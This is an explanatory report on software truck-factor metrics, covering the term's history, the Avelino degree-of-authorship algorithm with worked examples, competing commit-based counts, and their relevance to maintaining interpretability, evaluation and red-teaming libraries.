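# Truck factor metrics and what they show about AI safety libraries

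## What is a truck factor, and why compute one for AI safety libraries?

The truck factor of a software project is the smallest number of developers whose departure would leave the project in serious trouble. The name comes from a joke among programmers about how many colleagues a truck would have to hit before the work stopped. Many people call it the "bus factor", and some prefer "lottery factor", since a colleague who wins the lottery may also leave. A truck factor of one means that the project depends on a single person. Software engineering researchers estimate the number from records of who wrote and changed a project's code. Anyone can read these records for open-source projects, including the libraries people use to study the inside of AI models, test what the models can do, and attack them to find weaknesses.

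Suppose a project has ten files. Only Ana understands four of them, only Ben understands another three, and only Chloe understands the last three. Suppose also that the project is in serious trouble once more than half of its files have nobody left who understands them. If any one of the three leaves, that affects at most four files, which is below the threshold. If Ana and Ben both leave, it affects seven, so the truck factor is two. A hundred more contributors who each fixed one spelling mistake would not change the truck factor, since none of them could take over a file.

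The cut-off of one half is a convention. Jabrayilzade, Evtikhiev and colleagues (2022), in *Bus Factor In Practice*, surveyed 269 engineers, most of whom thought that a project gets into trouble before it has lost a fifth of its files. By that standard, Ana's departure is enough and the truck factor is one. Writers also describe the damaged project differently, as "stalled", "incapacitated" or "abandoned". Piccolo, De Meo and colleagues (2026), in *The Theory and Practice of Computing the Bus-Factor*, note that some researchers count how many people can safely leave, while others count the people in the smallest group whose departure does the damage. With the one-half cut-off, the example gives one by the first definition and two by the second, which is the usual one.

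### From a mailing list to a metric

In June 1994, McLay, an employee of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, returned from a meeting where the main objection to using Python, then a young programming language, was that it depended on its creator, Guido van Rossum. In *If Guido was hit by a bus?*, McLay (1994) raised the problem on the Python mailing list below a mock death notice. He guessed that someone else would take over the language, but reported that managers wanted to know who owned it and whom they could hold accountable. Managers also seemed to trust commercial vendors more than academic projects, because a researcher's product can disappear when the researcher's interests or job change.

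People on the list disagreed about how much this mattered. Friedrich (1994), writing from a NASA software project in *Re: If Guido was hit by a bus?*, said managers there had the same worry. Powers (1994), in another reply with the same title, thought Python was small enough for its users to revise in-house.

The question came up again in 2001, and this time Peters (2001), in *Python Risk*, answered it from the change records. He told the asker that the project's history would show van Rossum had done little Python coding since version 1.5.2, apart from "endless huge checkins" that adjusted licence and copyright notices. Counting changed lines would have credited van Rossum with the notices, while counting only real programming would have suggested that Python hardly needed him. But Peters wrote, in a passage that LeBlanc quotes in the same thread, that van Rossum's ability to say "no!" and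 make it stick had kept the language in one piece. He thought that without van Rossum, Python would have plenty of programmers but might splinter. Another reply in the thread was calmer, predicting that existing releases would go on working and that development would stagnate briefly before a group took over.

None of these messages used the term "truck factor". James Coplien, who wrote about how software teams organise themselves, was using "truck number" by August 1994, and Jabrayilzade and colleagues credit the definition to him. The idea then spread through agile development, a family of methods in which teams work in short cycles and often revise their plans. It especially suited one of these methods, extreme programming, whose followers program in pairs and want everybody to be able to work on all of the code. In *then three come along at once*, Keogh (2005) described an ideal in which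 an entire team could disappear and another could carry on smoothly from where it left off, though she admitted that her own team fell short. She had met the term before she came to extreme programming, which fits the 1994 date.

These teams estimated their truck factor by talking to each other. Around 2010, Nico Zazworka and colleagues gave the first formal definition so they could compute it and check whether teams followed extreme programming's rules. They applied it to five small student projects, assuming that anyone who had edited a file understood it. Filippo Ricca and colleagues tried the method on open-source projects and found that it did not scale past about 30 developers. *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016) introduced a faster procedure with a stricter test of who understands a file. Of the 133 popular GitHub projects it analyzed,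 65% had a truck factor of one or two. By July 2026, this kind of research, called repository mining, had covered nearly all public projects. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) covers 189.9 million, though it uses a cruder count, the fewest developers who together made half of a project's commits.

### What a repository records

A repository is a project's files together with the history of every recorded change to them. A version control system, most commonly Git, keeps this history. Git's *About Version Control* explains that everyone who copies a Git repository gets the full history along with the current files. The code and the evidence about who wrote it therefore remain available no matter who leaves the project, so an outsider can estimate a truck factor without asking the developers for anything.

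Git records a project's history as commits, each of which is a set of changes. According to Git's *Viewing the Commit History*, the log shows each commit's identifying code, author's name and e-mail address, date and short message, and can also show the files and lines that changed. Commits can differ greatly in size, but each counts as one in a plain count of commits. In the handbook's example, the first commit adds 54 lines in three files, and a later one replaces a single line to change a version number. Git also distinguishes the author, who wrote the change, from the committer, who last applied it, so when a core developer applies an outsider's correction, Git records both names.

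The Git log for a single file shows who created it, who has changed it since, and how often. Most truck factor estimates use this history. The history is less reliable when someone has renamed the file, because Git does not store renames and has to infer them from the contents.

The command *git blame* gives a finer view. It prints the last commit to change each line of a file, with the commit's author and date. The Git handbook shows its output for fourteen lines from a build script in the Linux operating-system kernel. Linus Torvalds appears beside five lines dated 2005, Cheng Renquan beside two from 2009, and Michal Marek beside seven from 2014. If someone else wrote an earlier version of Marek's seven lines, the output does not name that person. It also does not show whether any of the three still remembers why the lines are as they are.

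### What the record leaves out

Much of what people know about a project never appears in a commit. Jabrayilzade and colleagues give the example of a senior engineer who rarely writes code but reviews other people's changes and joins discussions. Such an engineer may understand the project better than anyone, yet an estimate based only on commits can miss them entirely, much as a count of van Rossum's programming in 2001 would have missed him.

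The same survey gives a rough idea of how much project knowledge comes from outside commits. The engineers ranked the ways in which knowledge of a project arises and spreads, and the researchers averaged the inverse of each rank, so a channel everybody put first would score 1 and one everybody put second would score 0.5. Commits scored highest at 0.560, followed by code reviews (0.403), discussions of reported problems (0.316), meetings in person (0.203) and direct messages (0.140). These engineers therefore considered commits the best single source, but they also gave other channels substantial weight. GitHub stores reviews and problem reports separately from commits, and the usual truck factor tools do not read them. Meetings and private messages leave no public record.

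This affects design decisions most. A commit contains the chosen solution and perhaps a sentence of explanation. The alternatives that failed, and the reasons they failed, tend to stay in conversations and memory. A developer of libgdx, a library for writing games, told Avelino and colleagues that the truck factor is mostly about the loss of such institutional memory, and that no automatic system can account for it unless all of a project's communication is public.

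AI coding tools add a newer difficulty. Wheeler (2026) argues in *The Substrate Collapse* that every estimate of this type assumes that whoever wrote a piece of code understood it. That assumption was never perfect, but it was reasonable as long as a person had to work out what the code should do in order to write it. When a developer merges code that an AI agent generated, the history may name the developer, and the commit looks the same whether they reviewed the code carefully, skimmed it or didn't read it. Wheeler concludes that the truck factor and related metrics are invalid as a class and that reweighting commits cannot fix them. His evidence does not support so strong a conclusion, because he does not measure how far authorship and understanding have diverged, and he presents the studies he cites as corroboration rather than proof. It is hard to dispute, though, that a name in the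 history is weaker evidence of understanding when an agent wrote the code than when the named person typed it.

### Knowledge, permission and paid time

The most obvious loss when a developer leaves is knowledge of the code, which can take a lot of work to replace. Jabrayilzade and colleagues interviewed twelve engineers at length, and eight had at some point had to revive a project that nobody understood any more. One reported that getting back on track took up to six person-months, and two had seen parts of a system rewritten from scratch.

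A project can also lose the only person with permission to change or release it. Somebody must be able to merge changes, which means accepting them into the official copy of the code, and somebody must hold the passwords or keys needed to release a new version under the name that users install. If the only holder disappears, a colleague who understands every file may still be unable to release a one-line repair. The colleague can start a separate copy under a new name, called a fork, but then has to persuade users to move. *Internal Vulnerabilities, External Threats* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes projects in which a few developers hold both the knowledge and the permissions. It also discusses the backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool, where an attacker spent years exploiting the community's trust and a tired maintainer. Giving permissions to more people therefore makes a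 project more resilient only if those people are trustworthy.

A project can also depend on paid time. A developer of IPython, an interactive environment for Python, wasn't worried about losing the people whom Avelino and colleagues had identified as essential, because they were paid to work on the project and it would hire others if they left. In PocketHub, an app for using GitHub on Android phones, one GitHub employee was the author of 78% of the source files. The app became almost inactive after GitHub stopped maintaining it, though three people still worked on it part time.

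A project can suffer one of these losses without the others. Van Rossum in 2001 had far more authority than his recent programming would suggest. Five developers may share the knowledge of a library evenly but all be paid from one grant, so the library could have a respectable truck factor and still lose all five when the grant ends. Commit-based estimates cover only knowledge, which they infer from authorship. Finding out who can publish a release or who pays the maintainers requires other documents or asking the project.

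### Libraries for interpretability, evaluation and red-teaming

A library is code that other programmers reuse in their own work. Interpretability libraries, such as TransformerLens, let researchers read and change the numbers a model computes as it processes text, to find out how it arrives at an answer. Academic groups, independent researchers and students rely on these libraries, often for whole series of experiments.

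Evaluation libraries give a model questions or tasks and score the results. Examples include Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, and the Language Model Evaluation Harness, from the research group EleutherAI. AI companies, government institutes and academics use them to compare models and to support claims about what a model can do. Red-teaming libraries, such as Nvidia's garak and Microsoft's PyRIT, send a model large numbers of hostile prompts and check whether any of them get past its safeguards. They are used mostly by security teams and researchers who want to find weaknesses before attackers do.

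The 2001 answer, that existing releases go on working, is less reassuring for AI safety libraries. An interpretability library has to match the internal structure of each new family of models, and a collection of attacks becomes less useful as developers train their models to resist those attacks. If the person who does this work leaves, the last release will still run on older models but may not work well on newer ones. Errors are also easy to miss. If an evaluation library picks the wrong answer out of a model's reply, it may report a wrong score without crashing, and the developer who chose the rule for finding the answer is the most likely to notice.

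Many of these libraries were also started by a student or researcher who will eventually move on, the same situation that made McLay's managers nervous. An AI engineer told Yang and colleagues about a tool that went unmaintained after its developer graduated. A truck factor is an easy first check for this risk, since the commit history is free to download and the calculation is the same for every library.

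Powers's reply from 1994 still partly holds, because the users of these libraries can generally program, and a well-staffed laboratory could maintain its own copy of a small one. But separate copies are a poor substitute for a shared evaluation library. Once two laboratories have changed their copies in different ways, the same model can get different scores from each, and comparable scores are much of the reason for sharing the library.

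## How does the standard algorithm get a truck factor from commit history?

The example of Ana, Ben and Chloe assumed that somebody already knew who understood each file. A repository contains no such list, so most of the work of estimating a truck factor goes into reconstructing one from the commits. The procedure that Avelino and colleagues published in 2016 has five steps:

1. List the project's source files.
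2. Merge the aliases of each developer, meaning the different names or e-mail addresses under which the same person commits.
3. Trace the history of each file.
4. Decide who the authors of each file are.
5. Remove the developers who author the most files, one at a time, until more than half of the files have no author left.

A "file author" is a developer whom the algorithm classifies as able to maintain the file from now on, whether or not that person created it. A file can have several authors. *What is the Truck Factor of Popular GitHub Applications?* (Avelino, Valente and Hora, 2015), an earlier version of the work, set a higher standard, under which an author should be able to lead other developers working on the file. Both versions use the same formula, which only counts events in the commit history, so the definitions describe what the researchers hoped the formula would capture.

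### From the repository to file histories

The first step is to list the source files in the latest version of the project, leaving out documentation, images, examples and code from other projects. Many repositories contain copies of outside libraries, and the developer who copied one in would otherwise look like the creator of every file in it. Linguist, GitHub's tool for working out which programming languages a project uses, recognises many of these copies by their file names. Avelino and colleagues then searched the top two levels of folders in each project by hand for copies that Linguist had missed and for plug-in files, which are largely independent files that the core of a project can run without. In Linux, for example, they excluded the drivers, the code for particular hardware devices. Across the 133 projects they studied, this cleaning removed about a third of the 373,115 files.

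The second step treats two pairs of name and e-mail address as one person if the addresses are the same or the names differ by at most one character. For example, "Bob.Rob" and "Bob Rob" count as one developer because only the full stop differs from the space. This simple rule can miss aliases or merge two different people.

In the third step, the algorithm goes through the commits and, for each change to a file, records the file's path, the developer, and whether the commit added, modified or renamed the file. It has Git detect renames so that a renamed file keeps its history. It credits the author of each change rather than the committer, because many contributors to open-source projects cannot commit to the official repository themselves, as Avelino explains in *Identifying Key Developers in Software Projects Using Code Authorship Metrics* (2018).

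After this step, the algorithm has a record of who created each file and how many times each developer has changed it since. It no longer uses the dates or sizes of the changes.

Avelino's research group, ASERG, has published the program that carries out these steps, *Truck-Factor*. Users can supply a list of known aliases and a list of files to leave out, but both are optional. Two people can therefore get different truck factors for the same repository, depending on which aliases and files they list.

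### The degree of authorship

The fourth step gives each developer a score for each file they have worked on. Avelino and colleagues call it the degree of authorship, or DOA:

DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 FA + 0.164 DL − 0.321 ln(1 + AC)

- FA, for "first authorship", is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise.
- DL, for "deliveries", is the number of changes the developer has made to the file.
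- AC, for "acceptances", is the number of changes that all other developers have made to it.

The symbol ln is the natural logarithm, which grows more slowly as its input grows, so the first change by somebody else lowers a developer's score by 0.22, while the tenth lowers it by only 0.03. Each of the developer's own changes adds 0.164, no matter how many came before. The formula does not depend on when changes were made, although Avelino and colleagues describe DL as "recency information".

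The weights come from a study of programmers' knowledge of their own code. Fritz, Ou and Murphy (2009), in *Degree-of-Knowledge*, showed seven professional Java developers randomly chosen pieces of code from their project and asked them to rate from one to five how well they knew each one. Five meant the developer could reproduce the code without looking at it, three meant they would have to investigate first, and one meant they did not know it at all. The researchers collected 246 ratings and used linear regression, which finds the weighted sum that comes closest to a set of observed values, to predict the ratings from three months of project history.

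The original formula had a fourth term for how much a developer had recently viewed and edited the code. Avelino and colleagues left it out because measuring it requires installing monitoring software on each developer's computer. The omission probably matters little, since only 7% of the rated pieces of code had a positive value for this term.

Even with the fourth term, the formula fit the ratings weakly. It accounted for a quarter of their variation, and its predictions were typically off by more than a point on the five-point scale. Fritz and colleagues also tried the weights on two developers at another site, where the scores and the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.38 (1 would mean that the scores put the pieces of code in the same order as the developers did, and 0 would mean no relation). The formula therefore reflects something about what developers know, but it is a rough guide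 to one person's knowledge of one file.

Later users also apply the weights far outside the conditions in which Fritz and colleagues derived them. The original ratings were of Java classes, methods and fields, some much smaller than a file. *Assessing Code Authorship* (2017) reuses the weights unchanged for the Linux kernel, a very different project with a much longer history. Someone who has changed a file a hundred times can score nearly 20, although the formula was built to predict ratings of at most five.

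### Two thresholds

To turn scores into a list of authors, the algorithm first divides each developer's DOA by the highest DOA anyone has for that file. The result is the normalised score, which is 1 for the top developer. A developer counts as an author of the file if both of these conditions hold:

- The normalised score is above 0.75.
- The DOA itself, before the division, is at least 3.293.

The second threshold equals the constant in the formula, so a developer passes it only if their credit for creating and changing the file is at least as large as the deduction for other people's changes.

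Avelino and colleagues chose these values by inspecting 120 files drawn at random from six popular projects, one for each programming language in their study: D3, Django, Rails, Linux, Elasticsearch and Composer. For each file, they compared the scores with a ranking of developers by the number of lines *git blame* attributed to them. Developers with normalised scores below 0.50 often looked doubtful as authors. With the thresholds at 0.75 and 3.293, 64% of the authors that the algorithm picked were first in the *git blame* ranking and 91% were in the top three. Another 7% were between fourth and eighth, and three authors did not appear in the ranking.

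This is reasonable evidence that the thresholds do not pick people at random. It is weaker evidence that they pick the people who understand the code, because *git blame* draws on the same commits and nobody asked the developers of those 120 files what they knew. The published figures also show only how the chosen authors ranked, not how many highly ranked developers the algorithm left out.

### One file with two developers

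Suppose Ana creates a file and changes it twice more, and then Ben changes it *n* times. This calculation counts the creation under FA only and not as a change as well, which follows Fritz and colleagues, who define deliveries as the changes after first authorship. Ana then has FA = 1, DL = 2 and AC = *n*. Ben has FA = 0, DL = *n* and AC = 2. Their scores are:

Ana: 3.293 + 1.098 + 0.164 × 2 − 0.321 ln(1 + *n*) = 4.719 − 0.321 ln(1 + *n*)

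Ben: 3.293 + 0.164*n* − 0.321 ln(3) = 2.940 + 0.164*n*

| Ben's changes | Ana's DOA | Ben's DOA | Lower score divided by higher | File authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.50 | 3.10 | 0.690 | Ana |
| 2 | 4.37 | 3.27 | 0.749 | Ana |
| 3 | 4.27 | 3.43 | 0.803 | Ana and Ben |
| 7 | 4.05 | 4.09 | 0.991 | Ana and Ben |
| 10 | 3.95 | 4.58 | 0.862 | Ana and Ben |
| 13 | 3.87 | 5.07 | 0.763 | Ana and Ben |
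| 14 | 3.85 | 5.24 | 0.735 | Ben |

Ben becomes an author with his third change and overtakes Ana with his seventh. After ten changes he has made more than three times as many as she has, but both are still authors. Ana loses her authorship only when Ben makes his fourteenth change. (If the creation also counted as an ordinary change, she would keep it until his sixteenth.)

The reason is that Ana gets 1.098 for creating the file and 0.164 for each later change, so creating a file counts as much as 6.7 changes to it. If a third person had created the file and Ana had only made her two changes, she would have stopped being an author at Ben's second change, because her score would have fallen to 3.27, just below the absolute threshold.

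The figure of 6.7 is uncertain. Fritz and colleagues report a standard error of 0.053 for the weight of a change, so the true weight could plausibly lie between about 0.06 and 0.27. Creating a file could then be worth from four to nineteen changes.

The result also depends on whether the later changes come from one person. Ana's score falls quite slowly, and she stops counting as an author at the fourteenth change mainly because Ben's score has risen far above hers. If fourteen people had made one change each, Ana would still be the only author, since none of them would reach 3.293. A library's founder can therefore remain the author of most of its files for years after others have taken over the daily work, as long as each of them makes only a few changes to any one file.

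With enough of these scattered changes, a file can end up with no author. If 84 people each changed Ana's file once, her score would drop just below 3.293, and nobody else's would come close to it. The absolute threshold therefore does not guarantee that every file has an author, although Avelino writes that every file in the Linux releases he studied has at least one. The published pseudocode, a simplified outline of the program, builds its list of files from each author's list of files. This suggests that a file with no author is left out of the calculation rather than counted as abandoned from the start.

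### Removing the top authors

The fifth step uses the list of authors and their files. The algorithm removes the developer who authors the most files, adds one to the truck factor and counts the files that still have an author. It repeats this until too few files have an author. The developers it has removed are the truck factor developers. A file is abandoned only once all of its authors have been removed. Every file counts equally, regardless of its length or importance.

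In another example, a repository has ten files. Ana is the only author of five files and shares a sixth with Ben. Ben is the only author of two more, and Cy of the last two. So Ana is an author of six files, Ben of three and Cy of two.

The pseudocode from 2016 removes authors until coverage, the share of files with at least one remaining author, is below 0.5. It removes Ana first. Five files then have no author, but Ben is still an author of the file he shared with Ana. Coverage is exactly 0.5, so the algorithm continues and removes Ben. Only Cy's two files still have an author, so it stops with a truck factor of two.

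*A Comparison of Three Algorithms for Computing Truck Factors* (Ferreira, Valente and Ferreira, 2017) restates the same algorithm with a slightly different stopping rule. The paper's pseudocode stops when at least half of the files are abandoned, which happens as soon as Ana has gone, so the truck factor is one.

The difference looks like a slip, because Ferreira and colleagues write in their text that the algorithm ends when more than 50% of the files are abandoned. The group's project page, ASERG's *Truck Factor*, gives the same rule. The slip may not have affected their results, since they ran the program Avelino's group had published.

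The two rules disagree only if a removal leaves exactly half of the files abandoned, which is unlikely in a project with thousands of files but can easily happen in a small library. In the example, adding an eleventh file makes the rules agree. Both give one if Ana is its sole author and two if Cy is. Anyone who reports a truck factor for a small repository should therefore say which rule they used, since a single file can decide whether the project appears to depend on one person.

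### Why the result can be too high

Computer scientists call this procedure greedy because it makes the choice that looks best at each step and never revises it. Avelino and colleagues use it because finding the smallest group whose departure would leave more than half of the files abandoned is computationally hard. The greedy procedure finds such a group, but there may be a smaller one.

This can happen when developers share files. Suppose a repository has ten files. Dan and Eve are joint authors of four, Finn is the only author of three, and Gita is the only author of the other three. If Finn and Gita leave, six files are abandoned, so the true truck factor under the one-half rule is two. The greedy algorithm removes Dan first because he has four files, but this abandons nothing because Eve still covers them. Removing Eve next abandons those four files, which is still less than half, so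 the algorithm must also remove Finn or Gita and returns a truck factor of three.

For a given list of authors, the greedy algorithm can only overestimate the truck factor, because it always finds a group whose departure would leave too many files without an author. If it gives a truck factor of one, no smaller group exists, although the list of authors may still be wrong.

When two developers author the same number of files, the algorithm removes whichever it finds first, which makes the result slightly arbitrary. The order in which it stores the names can affect which developers count toward the truck factor and, in some repositories, the truck factor itself.

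### Results for 133 popular projects

Avelino and colleagues began with the 100 most popular GitHub repositories in each of JavaScript, Python, Ruby, C/C++, Java and PHP. In each group, they dropped the repositories in the lowest quarter for number of developers, commits or files. They also dropped those that had received more than half of their files in fewer than 20 commits, a sign that the project had moved to GitHub without its earlier history. After they removed two near-duplicates, 133 projects remained, with a median of 197 developers.

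Most of those developers were not authors of any file. In the median project, 23% were authors of at least one, and in Backbone, a JavaScript library, six out of 248 were. Sprockets, a Ruby library for preparing a website's files, had 61 developers, 27 of whom had each changed one line in one commit.

The truck factors were lower still. The median was two, and three quarters of the projects had a truck factor of four or less. ASERG lists the result for each project, which gives this distribution:

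| Truck factor | Number of projects |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45 |
| 2 | 42 |
| 3–4 | 16 |
| 5–9 | 18 |
| 10–19 | 10 |
| 20 or more | 2 |

Avelino and colleagues report that 34% of the projects they studied had a truck factor of one and 31% had a truck factor of two. They excluded the projects with the fewest developers, so the share of all GitHub projects that depend on one person is probably higher.

Truck factors vary among popular tools for data analysis and machine learning. The data-analysis library pandas had a truck factor of two, the neural-network library Caffe had four, and scikit-learn, a general machine-learning library, had seven. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, was not among the 133, but ASERG's program estimated its truck factor at two in November 2016. So a widely used library backed by a large company can have the same estimate as a much smaller volunteer project.

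The distribution also depends on how the algorithm treats shared files. In the first version of their results, from July 2015, Avelino, Valente and Hora found that 46% of the same 133 projects had a truck factor of one. Two months later they posted a new version, with a comment that the improved procedure took account of files with several authors. The share with a truck factor of one fell to 34%. The truck factor of Moment, a JavaScript library for handling dates, rose from 2 to 19, and that of WordPress rose from 2 to 5. A file with two authors is abandoned only if both leave, so a project in which people often work on the same files can have a much higher truck factor than one in which each person works on separate files.

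The two highest truck factors on the list were 57 for Linux and 23 for Faker, a PHP library that generates made-up names and addresses for testing. Most of Faker's files are plug-ins from the community, so its score does not mean that 23 people understand its core. The Linux figure excludes drivers. The algorithm had to remove 57 of the kernel's leading authors before more than half of the non-driver files were abandoned.

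Authorship in Linux used to be more concentrated. Avelino traced it through 56 releases between 2005 and 2016, this time including drivers, and found that the share of files authored by the top developer fell from 45% to 10%. Authorship was still very uneven at the end of that period, when three quarters of the authors had at most 11 files each and a small group had hundreds.

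## What other counts are in use, and why do they disagree?

Many project dashboards report much simpler counts than Avelino's algorithm does. Suppose Ana has made 60 of a project's 100 commits, Ben 25 and Cy 15. Ana alone has made at least half, so by a 50% count the project depends on one person. Ana and Ben together have made 85, so by an 80% count it depends on two. The development distribution score (DDS), which is one minus the top committer's share, is 0.4. *Process-based Indicators of Vulnerability Re-Introducing Code Changes* (2025), a study of security flaws that came back in the image-processing program ImageMagick, uses "bus factor" for the total number of contributors, which would be three in this example.

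The arithmetic is right in every case. The numbers differ because they measure different things, and people often publish them under the same name.

### Counts of commits

Dashboards usually show the 50% count. CHAOSS, an open-source project that defines standard measures of software communities, used to call it "Bus Factor" and now calls it the contributor absence factor. In the example in CHAOSS's *Contributor Absence Factor*, eight people made 1,000, 433, 343, 332, 202, 90, 42 and 33 contributions. Half of the total is 1,237.5 and the top two people made 1,433, so the factor is two. Contributions can include comments, problem reports and documentation as well as commits.

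Other researchers use a threshold of 80%. Tatschner, Heinl and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking Down Software Cluster Bombs*, applied this count to 165 packages central to a Linux distribution. The median was six and the highest was 212, for gdk-pixbuf, an image-loading library. Avelino's algorithm gave the Linux kernel, which is far larger than gdk-pixbuf, a truck factor of 57. An 80% count can be very large because reaching 80% may require including many occasional contributors.

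The DDS depends only on the top committer. The website ecosyste.ms lists it for individual repositories, including one with 644 commits by 46 people and a DDS of 0.73, which means that the top committer made 27% of the commits. The 50% count is one exactly when the DDS is 0.5 or less. Above that point the two can drift apart, as the last two rows of this table show:

| Commits | 50% count | 80% count | DDS |
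|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 25 and 15 | 1 | 2 | 0.40 |
| The eight people in the CHAOSS example | 2 | 4 | 0.60 |
| 40 by one person, 1 each by 60 others | 11 | 41 | 0.60 |

The project in the last row has one maintainer and sixty contributors who each made one commit. Its 50% count is eleven, even though losing the maintainer alone would leave only those one-time contributors.

The 50% count hardly varies between projects. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* reports that, once aliases are merged, the count is one for 96.5% of the projects covered. It can therefore pick out the few projects with broader activity but cannot rank the rest.

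A commit count also doesn't depend on which files the commits changed. Suppose the project with 60, 25 and 15 commits has ten files, and all of Ana's 60 commits were to two of them. Ben created four others and Cy the last four, and nobody has changed anyone else's files. Avelino's algorithm removes Ben and then Cy, which leaves eight files without an author. The truck factor is therefore two, counting Ben and Cy, while the 50% count includes only Ana.

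People who use the same count may interpret it differently. openCode, the German public sector's code-sharing platform, awards a badge to projects whose contributor absence factor over the past six months is at least two. Its *Contributor Absence Factor* describes the measure as the number of people who can leave without the project becoming orphaned. By that description, a project with a value of one could safely lose one person, but under the CHAOSS definition, the same value means that one person made at least half of the contributions and is the person whose departure would hurt the project most.

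The six-month window also matters, because a count over a project's whole history can still include a founder who left years ago. A window does not solve this entirely. *chaoss metrics in 2026* (2026), a critique of the CHAOSS definitions, describes projects where the only maintainer has left but their account still merges automatic updates. These projects still get a count of one, the same as if the maintainer were still working.

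### Who knows a file?

Methods based on individual files differ widely in whom they count as understanding a file. Zazworka's method, the earliest, counts anyone who has ever changed it. If Ana creates a file and fourteen people each correct one line, this method counts all fifteen as able to maintain it, while the degree of authorship (DOA) counts only Ana. Zazworka's rule therefore tends to make a project with many casual contributors look safe.

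Cosentino, Cánovas Izquierdo and Cabot (2015), in *Assessing the Bus Factor of Git Repositories*, assign each developer a percentage of the knowledge of a file. If *N* people have ever changed the file, a primary developer holds at least 1/*N* of the knowledge, and a secondary developer holds less than that but at least half of it. The file's truck factor is the number of primary and secondary developers. In their example, four people hold 36%, 32%, 20% and 12%. The thresholds are 25% and 12.5%, so the first two people are primary developers, the third is a secondary developer, and the truck factor is three.

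The percentages depend on how one measures knowledge, and the tool offers four ways:

- The last person to change a line gets all the credit for it.
- Every change counts equally.
- Consecutive changes by the same person count as one.
- Consecutive changes count as one, and later changes weigh more than earlier ones.

When Cosentino and colleagues tested the tool on their own projects, it gave an unexpectedly high share to one developer who made small, frequent commits. They suggest the last two measures for such cases. They illustrate the options with a two-line file. Developers A, B and C changed the first line in the order A, B, A, B, B, C and the second in the order A, B, A, C, B, C.

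| Measure | A | B | C | Truck factor of the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last change only | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| All changes equal | 33.3% | 41.7% | 25.0% | 3 |
| Consecutive changes merged | 36.7% | 36.7% | 26.7% | 3 |
| Merged, later changes weigh more | 22.9% | 36.7% | 40.5% | 3 |

(The paper's figures in the last row differ slightly because it swaps A's and C's shares of the first line.) Depending on the count, the same twelve changes can make B or C the leading expert, or tie A and B, and the truck factor can be one or three.

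For a whole project, the tool adds up each person's percentages across all files, divides by the number of files and applies the same two thresholds. It also lets users simulate departures, but it does not calculate the truck factor by removing people. In the example project from the start of this report, Ana understood four files and Ben and Chloe three each. Their shares are 40%, 30% and 30%, all above the lower threshold of 16.7%, so the tool gives a truck factor of three. Removing people one at a time gives two, because once Ana and Ben have left, nobody understands seven of the ten files. Cosentino's rule assumes that any one key developer could carry on alone, which is plausible for a single file but much less so for a project of several thousand files.

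The thresholds also fall as the number of contributors rises. If the commits of 60, 25 and 15 all went to one file, the thresholds would be 33.3% and 16.7%. Cy's 15% would be below both, and the truck factor would be two. If a fourth person then corrects one spelling mistake, the thresholds drop to 25% and 12.5%, Cy becomes a secondary developer, and the truck factor rises to three, although only the fourth person has learned anything about the file. In a project with over a thousand contributors, the lower threshold is below 0.05%. *Guiding Effort Allocation in Open-Source Software Projects Using Bus Factor Analysis* (Lisan and Norris, 2024) applied versions of this rule to Spack, a scientific software installer with 1,164 contributors, and got truck factors of 172 and 211.

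A more recent approach keeps Avelino's removal procedure but replaces the DOA. Cury and Avelino (2024), in *Knowledge Islands*, use the degree of expertise (DOE), which takes account of time and of how much code each person added:

DOE = 5.282 + 0.232 ln(1 + Adds) + 0.362 FA − 0.194 ln(1 + NumDays) − 0.288 ln(Size)

- Adds is the number of lines the developer has added to the file.
- FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise.
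- NumDays is the number of days since the developer last changed the file.
- Size is the file's current number of lines.

Suppose Ana created a file that is now 400 lines long. She added 300 lines but has not changed it for two years, while Ben added 100 lines and last changed it ten days ago. Ana's DOE is 3.96 and Ben's is 4.16. If Ana had also last changed the file ten days ago, hers would be 4.78. Under this formula, someone who last changed the file a year ago needs to have added about 140 times as many lines as someone who changed it today to get the same score. Ana's absence does not affect her DOA, which falls only when other people change the file.

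However, the formula gives contributors to the same file similar scores. A newcomer who added a single line to Ana's file today would score 3.72, not far below Ana. Who counts as an author therefore depends heavily on the algorithm's cut-off, and the cut-offs chosen for the DOA would not work well here. With a normalised threshold of 0.75, the newcomer would count as an author.

Cury and Avelino's tool calculates a truck factor for the whole project and for each folder, and marks truck factor developers who have made no commits for a year. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) uses the same combination of the DOE and Avelino's procedure to study how AI-generated code affects the estimates.

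### Who leaves?

Avelino's algorithm assumes that the most important people leave first. *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss*, by Rigby, Zhou and colleagues, instead estimates how much knowledge a project should expect to lose through ordinary turnover. Its method comes from finance, where "value at risk" means a loss so large that only a small share of outcomes, such as 5%, are worse. They applied it to Google's Chrome browser and a project at the telecommunications company Avaya. In the Avaya project, the loss that only 5% of outcomes exceeded was about five times the median loss.

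The method attributes lines by *git blame* and counts a file as abandoned when at least 90% of its lines belong to people who have left. This threshold prevents a trivial contribution from keeping a file off the abandoned list, but the people who remain may still understand little of the file. If Ana leaves and 89% of a file's lines were hers, the file isn't counted as abandoned, because someone still on the project last changed the other 11%.

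Ferreira and colleagues used this method to calculate a truck factor by drawing 1,000 random groups of one developer, then 1,000 groups of two, and so on up to 200. The truck factor was the size of the first group whose departure would leave at least half of the files abandoned. This works badly when only a few of many developers matter. Grape, a Ruby library for building web interfaces, had 230 contributors, and its developers put its truck factor at four. There are more than 113 million ways to choose four people out of 230, so 1,000 random draws have less than one chance in 100,000 of including the right four. Larger groups are more likely to contain all the key people, along with many who make no difference, and the method found no group that met this threshold until the groups reached around sixty people. When Ferreira and colleagues repeated the calculation with 2,000 draws per size,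 their estimates for Grape varied by as much as 21 between runs.

This is mainly a problem with using random departures to search for the smallest group, which was not the method's original purpose. Rigby and colleagues thought it unrealistic for a large project to lose all its key developers at once, and suggested the name "Airplane Factor" for such a disaster. Their objection is much weaker for a small library, which may lose all its key developers when one person changes jobs.

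Lisan and Norris show how much these methods disagree on Hypre, a 34-contributor library for solving large systems of equations. Cosentino's tool, which counts commits, gave a truck factor of 5. The same rule gave 10 when Lisan and Norris counted changed lines, and 12 when they measured how much the text of those lines had changed, so that renaming a variable counted for little. Rigby's method gave 29, although Lisan and Norris drew only ten groups of each size to save time.

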